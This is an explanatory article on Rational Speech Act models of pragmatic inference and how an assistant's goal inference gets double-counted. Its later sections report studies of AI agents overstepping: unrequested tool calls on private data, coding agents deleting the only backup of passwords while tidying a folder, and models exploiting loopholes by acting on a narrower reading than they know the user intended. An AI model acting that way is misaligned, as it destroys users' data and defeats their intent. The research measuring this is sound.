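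| Meaning of "some" | Says "some" if not all passed | Says "some" if all passed | Listener's belief in this meaning after "some" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some and possibly all | 1 | 1/3 | 47% |
| Some but not all | 1 | 0 | 35% |
| All | 0 | 1/2 | 18% |

Adding up the columns gives odds of 2 to 5/6, so the listener assigns "not all" a probability of 71%. Even a listener who becomes certain that not all passed remains evenly split between the first two meanings, because the speaker would have said "some" under either one. The listener can therefore recover the message without settling whether "not all" was part of the meaning of "some".

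The model can also separate the two longer sentences. If "some" might mean "some but not all", plain "some" might exclude the state where everyone passed, but "some or all" still includes it. To get this result, Bergen and colleagues had to apply the uncertainty to individual words instead of whole sentences.

In their account, every candidate meaning still has to entail the basic one, so a fixed lexicon limits what the words can mean. But the account changes what we can conclude from a base that looks pragmatic. Suppose "some" is truly ambiguous, and half of all speakers use it to mean "some but not all". Averaging the two meanings gives "not all" a probability of 75% before any reasoning, the same as a base that has absorbed the implicature. In the ambiguous case, the correct answer is 86%, which comes from one round of reasoning with each meaning kept separate. Running RSA on the averaged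 base gives 83%, which is slightly too low. So if a language model gives 75%, whether another round is appropriate depends on how that figure arose.

Human judgements don't give direct access to the literal layer either. Scontras and colleagues report that several researchers model truth-value judgements as speakers' decisions about whether to use the sentence to describe the situation. On that view, someone who calls "some elephants are mammals" false may be refusing to say it, and their answer reflects S1. A base fitted to such answers would already contain S1's preferences.

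Fitted meanings can still be useful when their status is unclear. Scontras and colleagues describe work by Schöller and Franke that estimated how large a number has to be to count as "many" and how small it has to be to count as "few", with separate thresholds for each context. Fitting is useful here because an RSA model needs values for these thresholds and dictionaries don't provide them.

### Weakening what is added

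If the modeller cannot access the literal layer, they can keep the pragmatic base and add less reasoning to it, but the right amount differs between inferences. In the table, the right answer is 75% for both inferences. The base already includes the inference from "some", but not the contrast between the plain apple pie and the crumb-topped one.

| What is added to the base | "Not all" after "some" | Plain pie after "apple pie" |
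|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 50% |
| One round, α = 1 | 83% | 75% |
| Halfway between those two | 79% | 63% |
| One round, α = 0.5 | 75% | 71% |
| One round, α = 1, then flattened to fit "some" | 75% | 68% |

The third row shows the geometric mean of the odds with and without reasoning. This leaves half the error in "some" and loses about half of the useful inference about the pie.

Lowering α works better here, partly because 0.5 happens to suit a base at 75%. As α approaches 0, the answer goes to 67% whatever the base was, because the speaker then picks true sentences at random. A modeller who lowers α to be cautious may therefore erase a well-founded inference the model had already made. Some systems keep α at 1, as *(RSA)^2* and the Wavelength study did.

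Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, used a different mixture. They trained a listener to follow instructions, such as directions through a virtual building, and a separate speaker to write them. Their pragmatic listener picked the actions s with the highest

$$S_0(u\mid s)^{\lambda}\,L_0(s\mid u)^{1-\lambda}$$

and they chose λ on development data. They gave several reasons for keeping L0 in the score. People's own interpretations seem to mix reasoning with simpler habits, and a trained network can give unreliable scores to inputs unlike its training examples.

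One advantage of this mixture, which the paper doesn't mention, is that it can't repeat an inference that both networks have absorbed equally. If the two networks agreed perfectly and all actions were equally likely beforehand, the exponents would add up to 1 and the product would be L0 again. Any gain therefore has to come from cases where the networks disagree. The plain product in the Wavelength study can repeat a shared inference because its exponents add up to 2.

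The gains varied widely. On long sets of directions, accuracy rose from 24.8% to 34.1% in one version of the task and from 13.5% to 24.5% in another. In three tasks about moving objects around, the gains were 2.3 points, 1.8 points and zero. Combining more networks doesn't explain the gains, because with 20 networks in total, ten listeners and ten speakers reached 71.6% on single directions, compared with 68.5% for twenty listeners.

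For speakers, Fried and colleagues chose the λ that made the wording most similar to human instructions on the development data. In a task about mixing coloured liquids, people followed the resulting instructions correctly 75% of the time, up from 29%, but the wording had become slightly less similar to human instructions on the test data. A speaker calibrated to what people write can therefore end up with different settings from one calibrated to what people understand.

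Calibrating a listener means collecting human judgements of the same sentences and choosing α, λ or a final correction to match them. The correction in the last row of the table raises RSA's odds to the power 0.68, which turns 83% into 75%. It was fitted only to "some", and it makes the inference about the pie too weak. A correction fitted only to contrasts like the pie would leave the inference from "some" too strong. Separate settings for each word would remove the conflict, but they would require human data for each word and wouldn't cover new words. The calibration set should therefore contain both kinds of inference, and the modeller should check the result on words outside the set.

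Scontras and colleagues add that ratings on a scale aren't probabilities, so the modeller also has to account for how people use the scale. As in the study of exaggerated prices, this adjustment is hard to tell apart from a correction for over-strengthening.

It is also possible to leave out the simulated literal listener. A language model that already chooses words like S1 can take S1's place, and Bayes' rule then gives the pragmatic listener directly:

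$$L_1(s\mid u)\propto P(s)\,P_{LM}(u\mid s)$$

If the model produces "some" every time when some but not all passed, and one time in three when everyone passed, the method gives "not all" a probability of 75%. It requires no choice of α and no second comparison of "some" with "all". But it needs accurate probabilities for what a speaker would say in each state, and these are hard to get. In the study of exaggerated prices, models' ratings of this kind matched people less well than hand-written meanings did.

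### When training has already done the reasoning

A modeller can also use RSA to produce training examples. Training on these builds the reasoning into the model's weights, so it gives pragmatic answers without running the recursion. Andreas and Klein's early attempt at this performed much worse than explicit reasoning.

*Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (Vaduguru, Fried and Pu, 2023) reports more success with regular expressions. A user gives examples of text that should or shouldn't match, and the program guesses the pattern. Someone who wants "one or more a's, then any number of b's" might give "ab", which many other patterns also match.

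The procedure, called PRAX, starts with a speaker and a listener trained on randomly chosen examples. In each round, the speaker generates examples for a target pattern, the listener generates rival patterns, and the RSA formulas select the example that best separates the target from its rivals. Both networks then train on the selected examples. When 11 people gave the examples, the original listener found the intended pattern within ten turns 43% of the time, compared with 66% after PRAX. A listener trained on 400 patterns with human-written examples reached 59%.

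Performance rose over the first few rounds and then levelled off. The repeated rounds didn't compound the inference as they would in the exam example, because PRAX built a new literal base each round by checking which strings each pattern matched, and never used the listener's probabilities for this. Vaduguru and colleagues also chose when to stop by testing on 40 patterns with human-written examples, which is a form of calibration.

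Ordinary sentences have no such test. Filling the table with the current model's own interpretations would make each round strengthen the inferences from the last, and the final weights would not show how many rounds had produced the result.

Even one round of such training affects whether a modeller should add RSA afterwards. PRAX's listener answered directly, and its training examples already reflected pragmatic reasoning, so wrapping it in RSA would apply that reasoning again. The same risk could arise with general language models. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which a speaker reveals one feature of a hidden object per turn and a listener narrows down the candidates, with RSA defining the rational moves for both. A model taught to play this game well would have been trained directly in S1's and L1's reasoning, and someone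 who later used it as L0 might not know about that training.

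## Errors when an assistant infers goals from instructions

An assistant has to work out what people want from what they tell it to do. If it infers a goal too confidently, it may act when it should have asked. The usual formula for the inference is Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{instruction}) \propto P(\text{instruction}\mid\text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})$$

The prior, P(goal), is how likely the person was to have this goal before they spoke. P(instruction | goal) is how likely someone with that goal is to give this instruction. A language model often supplies this second probability because it can assign a probability to any sentence, including ones the designer never thought of.

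The language model takes the place of RSA's pragmatic speaker, S1, so applying Bayes' rule alone counts the model's pragmatics only once. The designer double-counts them by also giving extra weight to instructions that a listener would easily understand, or by treating the inferred goal as a literal meaning and reasoning about it again.

### Inverse planning with a language model

Inverse planning infers a person's goal by working out which goal would make their behaviour a sensible plan. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) extended it to instructions with a system called CLIPS. In one test, a person and a robot share a grid of locked doors and coloured keys, and the person wants one of four gems. The robot watches the person move, receives an instruction such as "Can you pass me the red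 key?", and has to help.

For each gem, CLIPS works out an efficient plan for the person and the robot together. It keeps the steps that people are likely to mention, such as picking up a key, and picks up to three of them at random to form a command. The language model then gives the probability that someone would word this command as the sentence the robot received. In simplified form, with g for the goal, a for the person's actions, u for the instruction and c for the command, the inference is

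$$P(g\mid u,a)\propto P(g)\,P(a\mid g)\sum_c P_{LM}(u\mid c)\,P(c\mid g)$$

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe CLIPS, which gives every goal the same prior, as an application of the RSA framework, but it adds no further pragmatic step. Its simulated speaker chooses at random which planned actions to mention, without comparing how well a listener could recover the goal from different instructions. The language model receives the command but not the goal, so its learned pragmatics can affect the wording but not which actions the speaker mentions. There is therefore little pragmatic reasoning for CLIPS to count twice. Replacing the random choice with an RSA speaker would add a first round of reasoning about which actions to mention.

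The table shows results for 30 problems on the grid, with answers from 100 people for comparison.

| Who inferred the goal | Probability given to the true goal | Share of chosen actions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 74% | 97% |
| CLIPS without the person's actions | 55% | 90% |
| CLIPS without the instruction | 31% | 43% |
| Literal assistant, most efficient version | not measured | 65% |
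| People | 67% | 83% |

The literal assistant carried out the command without considering the person's goal. When someone asked for one red key but needed two to reach the red gem, CLIPS fetched both and the literal assistant fetched one. The comparison is slightly uneven because, on the grid, the literal assistant used a language model with post-training, while CLIPS used a base model, which has none. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues preferred base models for CLIPS because post-training can make a model's probabilities overconfident.

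CLIPS gave the true goal a higher probability than people did, but this doesn't show that it over-strengthened. People ticked every gem they thought likely, so their 67% for the true goal was derived from those ticks, not stated by anyone. CLIPS's inferences correlated with people's at 0.93, but a correlation can't show whether CLIPS was overconfident.

Overconfidence would matter because CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals it still treats as possible. In one problem, the person asked for a red door to be unlocked when there were two, and CLIPS chose the door that led to both the blue gem and the green one. If double-counting had put nearly all the probability on one gem, CLIPS would have had less reason to choose a door that also led to the other. CLIPS also could not ask which door the person meant, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest adding questions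 as a next step.

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) gives the language model a larger role. The model predicts what a person would do under each candidate goal, and a second step scores how well the predictions match what the person did. These scores replace the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Unlike CLIPS, this method risks counting a goal's initial plausibility twice, because the scores may already reflect it before they are multiplied by a prior.

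### Archiving some of the files

Suppose an assistant receives the instruction "archive some of the files". The person probably wants to leave some files unarchived, but may not mind if the assistant archives the whole folder. The assistant acts without asking once it is 80% sure that the person means "not all".

With the numbers from the exam example, one round of reasoning gives "not all" a probability of 75%, so the assistant asks the user to clarify. If it counts the inference twice, the probability rises to 83% and the assistant goes ahead without asking.

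The 80% can come from a standard rule for weighing two kinds of mistake, which Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OverAct*, apply to AI agents that use software tools. Applied here, the assistant should act if its probability of being right is above

$$\frac{c_{\text{wrong}}}{c_{\text{wrong}}+c_{\text{ask}}}$$

where c_wrong is the cost of a wrong action and c_ask is the cost of a needless question. If a wrong action is four times as bad as a needless question, the threshold is 4/5. At a true probability of 75%, acting costs an average of 1.00 needless questions and asking costs 0.75, so double-counting makes the outcome a third worse.

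The extra round also changes the effective threshold. With α at 1, it adds 2 to the odds, so the assistant acts whenever the correct probability is above 67%. That threshold would be right if a wrong action were only twice as bad as a needless question. The table shows which correct probabilities an extra round pushes over the threshold.

| Threshold for acting | Pushed over when α = 1 | Pushed over when α = 4 |
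|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% to 80% | 24% to 80% |
| 95% | 94.4% to 95% | 51% to 95% |
| 99% | 98.98% to 99% | 68% to 99% |

A cautious threshold protects almost completely when α is 1 but very little when α is 4. Outside these ranges, double-counting doesn't change what the assistant does. For example, under the exam numbers, someone who wants every file archived says "some" one time in three, which is probably too often. If they say it one time in twenty, the correct probability that they don't want every file archived is 95%, and an assistant with an 80% threshold acts whether or not it double-counts.

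As with a correction to the reasoning itself, a threshold calibrated only on "some" could be wrong for other instructions.

### Assuming that people are teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019) asked in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* whether it is worse for a robot to read too much or too little into a person's behaviour. Their "literal" human only pursues a goal, while their "pedagogic" human also acts to teach the robot what that goal is. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is pedagogic.

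In one illustration, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement but not whether they may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person walks on each equally often, and a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. When someone takes the pavement, a robot that assumes the person is literal and starts with equal priors gives "grass is forbidden" a probability of 2/3. A robot that assumes the person is pedagogic is certain of it. This is the same kind of inference as from "some" to "not all", with the grass as the alternative the person didn't choose.

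Let H₀ and R₀ be the literal human and robot, H₁ and R₁ the pedagogic ones, and U the payoff they share. Milli and Dragan proved that

$$U(H_0,R_1)\le U(H_0,R_0)\le U(H_1,R_0)\le U(H_1,R_1)$$

The proof takes one step for each inequality, from left to right. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so replacing it with R₁ can't raise the payoff. H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, by definition. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so replacing it with R₀ can't raise the payoff. The same ranking holds between any higher level of the recursion and the next. The payoff is therefore lowest when the robot reasons one step too deeply about the person, which double-counting can cause.

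However, the two mismatched pairs involve different people, so the theorem doesn't show whether reasoning too deeply or not deeply enough is worse with the same person. It does show that a designer who doesn't know which kind of person will use the robot gets a better worst case from the literal one. If most people are pedagogic, the pedagogic robot could still do better on average.

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Participants moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, crossing tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per tile, so there were eight possible sets of rules. In one condition, participants were rewarded only for their own score. In the other, they also earned the points of a learner who would watch their route and then play on a different grid. The robots inferred the rules from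 the routes.

As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching, although that difference could be chance. The pedagogic robot did better when simulated teachers followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the problem was that real people differed from the model.

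Part of the difference arose because some people who were given a reason to teach didn't teach in the way the pedagogic model predicts. That model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. Simulating this mixture of people reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly changed the literal robot's, but the effect was too small to explain the result with real people. Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of the mixture didn't help.

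Milli and Dragan also proved that a model can predict behaviour better than another and still be worse for inferring goals. In their example of nine observations, one model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as the other does, but gives the true goals a probability of only 12.5%, compared with the other's 14.8%. This matters for goal inference with language models because they are pretrained to predict what people write, and a model that predicts instructions better won't necessarily supply a better P(instruction | goal).

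The experiment involved routes across a grid, and people have no practice signalling through coloured tiles. Its results may therefore not carry over to words such as "some", which people have used all their lives.

### Withdrawing an inference that keeps failing

People differ in how much they leave for a listener to infer, so an assistant should be able to stop drawing an inference that keeps turning out wrong. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a block-building game. An instruction might ask for three blue blocks and then for "two blocks" beside them, without giving a colour. The natural inference is that these two are also blue.

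The models followed building instructions from two speakers and learned after every turn what the speaker had wanted. Each speaker gave 8 complete instructions and some incomplete ones. When an instruction was incomplete, the natural inference was always right with "Pragmatic Pia", but with "Literal Lisa" it was right for only 4 of 12.

In one version of the game, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's average rating was 0.6 points lower for Lisa than for Pia, Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.28 lower and Claude Opus 4.5's was 0.1 lower. Confidence in complete instructions didn't depend on the speaker. Bila and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' representations distinguish literal content from inference, which would help anyone trying to extract a literal base. But a model could produce the same ratings by learning that Lisa's shorter instructions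 often lead to mistakes.

In another version, a correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question lost 5. Acting on an inference that is right with probability p earns 20p − 10 points on average, while asking and then building correctly earns 5. Asking therefore scores higher on average whenever p is below 75%. A builder who knows both speakers should ask Lisa about all 12 incomplete instructions and never ask Pia.

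| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

Neither GPT-5.1 nor Gemini used what it had learned about the speakers to decide sensibly when to ask questions. GPT-5.1 changed its confidence the most but almost never asked. On Lisa's incomplete instructions, always following the natural inference loses 40 points, while asking every time earns 60. Gemini asked Lisa the right number of questions but lost nearly 60 points by asking Pia questions it didn't need to ask.

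People seem to adjust more. In a related experiment, the 40 participants who asked at least one question asked on 37.1% of trials with the literal speaker and 27.5% with the pragmatic one. These participants were only half the sample, and their questions went unanswered and carried no penalty.

Correcting the strength of the inference isn't enough to fix this, because an assistant with the right level of confidence can still fail to ask the user for clarification.

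### Doing too much and doing too little

Current agents often do more than people ask, even without an added RSA layer. Zhang and colleagues gave seven models tools for reading private data and requests such as "check my balance". All seven used tools that the request didn't require, making about 0.7 extra calls per request on average. They rarely made extra calls when the request was precise, but made 2.7 times as many calls as necessary when it was vague.

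Human raters judged 71.2% of a sample of the extra calls unwanted and 11.8% wanted. Even for vague requests, where the person might have wanted more, the raters judged 63.9% unwanted. Models made slightly more calls when they had to justify each planned call first. A separate step that removed unjustified calls reduced the number.

Coding agents can do more lasting damage. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to tidy a folder containing two junk files and the only backup of some passwords and keys. Three deleted the backup. Across paired tasks, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but overstepped in 17.1% of them when the researchers removed that statement.

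These results don't show that the agents inferred the wrong goal, because an agent that is overconfident and one that acts on little confidence can take the same action. The agent program a model runs in also strongly affects how often it oversteps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in between 1.1% and 27.7% of runs depending on the program, and the program that asks before continuing had the lowest rates. *SNARE* (2026), which searched for tasks that provoke overstepping and found it in about one in five, also attributes most of the variation to the agent program.

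The opposite error also occurs. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many of their objects as possible while complying with the user, who then asked for "some". Llama 3.1 70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. When asked separately, it always answered that the user wanted more than one. Gemini 2.0 Flash also tended to give one, even when it had 10,000.

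The study shows that a model can identify what the user wants and still act on a narrower reading that suits a competing instruction. Stronger pragmatic inference wouldn't prevent this, because the model had already inferred what the user wanted. The study compares "one" with "more than one", so it doesn't test the inference from "some" to "not all".

Missing an implied request also makes an assistant less useful. *Implicature in Interaction* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) uses 30 written messages such as "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing", which implies a request for help. People rated models' answers as more relevant and of higher quality when the models were told what kind of response the message called for. Most of the models were small or several years old. This hint always matched the intended meaning, so the result shows the value of a correct inference rather than a stronger one.

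Which error is worse depends on how much harm a mistake does. When actions are reversible and mistakes do little harm, inferring too little can easily be worse than double-counting. In the earlier example with the files, suppose the correct probability of "not all" is 95%. An assistant that uses only the literal meaning puts the probability at 50% and asks, for an average loss equal to 0.95 needless questions. Acting would have had an average loss of 0.20. Inferring too little therefore adds 0.75 to the average loss per request, three times the 0.25 added by double-counting when the correct probability was 75%.

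An assistant should be more certain before it acts when a mistake would be permanent. Suppose wrongly deleting a backup is as bad as asking 1,000 needless questions, so the assistant should delete it only if it is at least 99.9% sure the person wants it gone. Suppose also that the evidence justifies only 95% confidence. If the inference works like the one from "some", an extra round of pragmatic reasoning with α at 1 leaves the assistant below the threshold, so it asks. With α at 4, the extra round raises its confidence above 99.999%, so it deletes the backup. The expected harm of deleting is equal to that of 50 needless questions, while the expected harm of asking is less than that of one.
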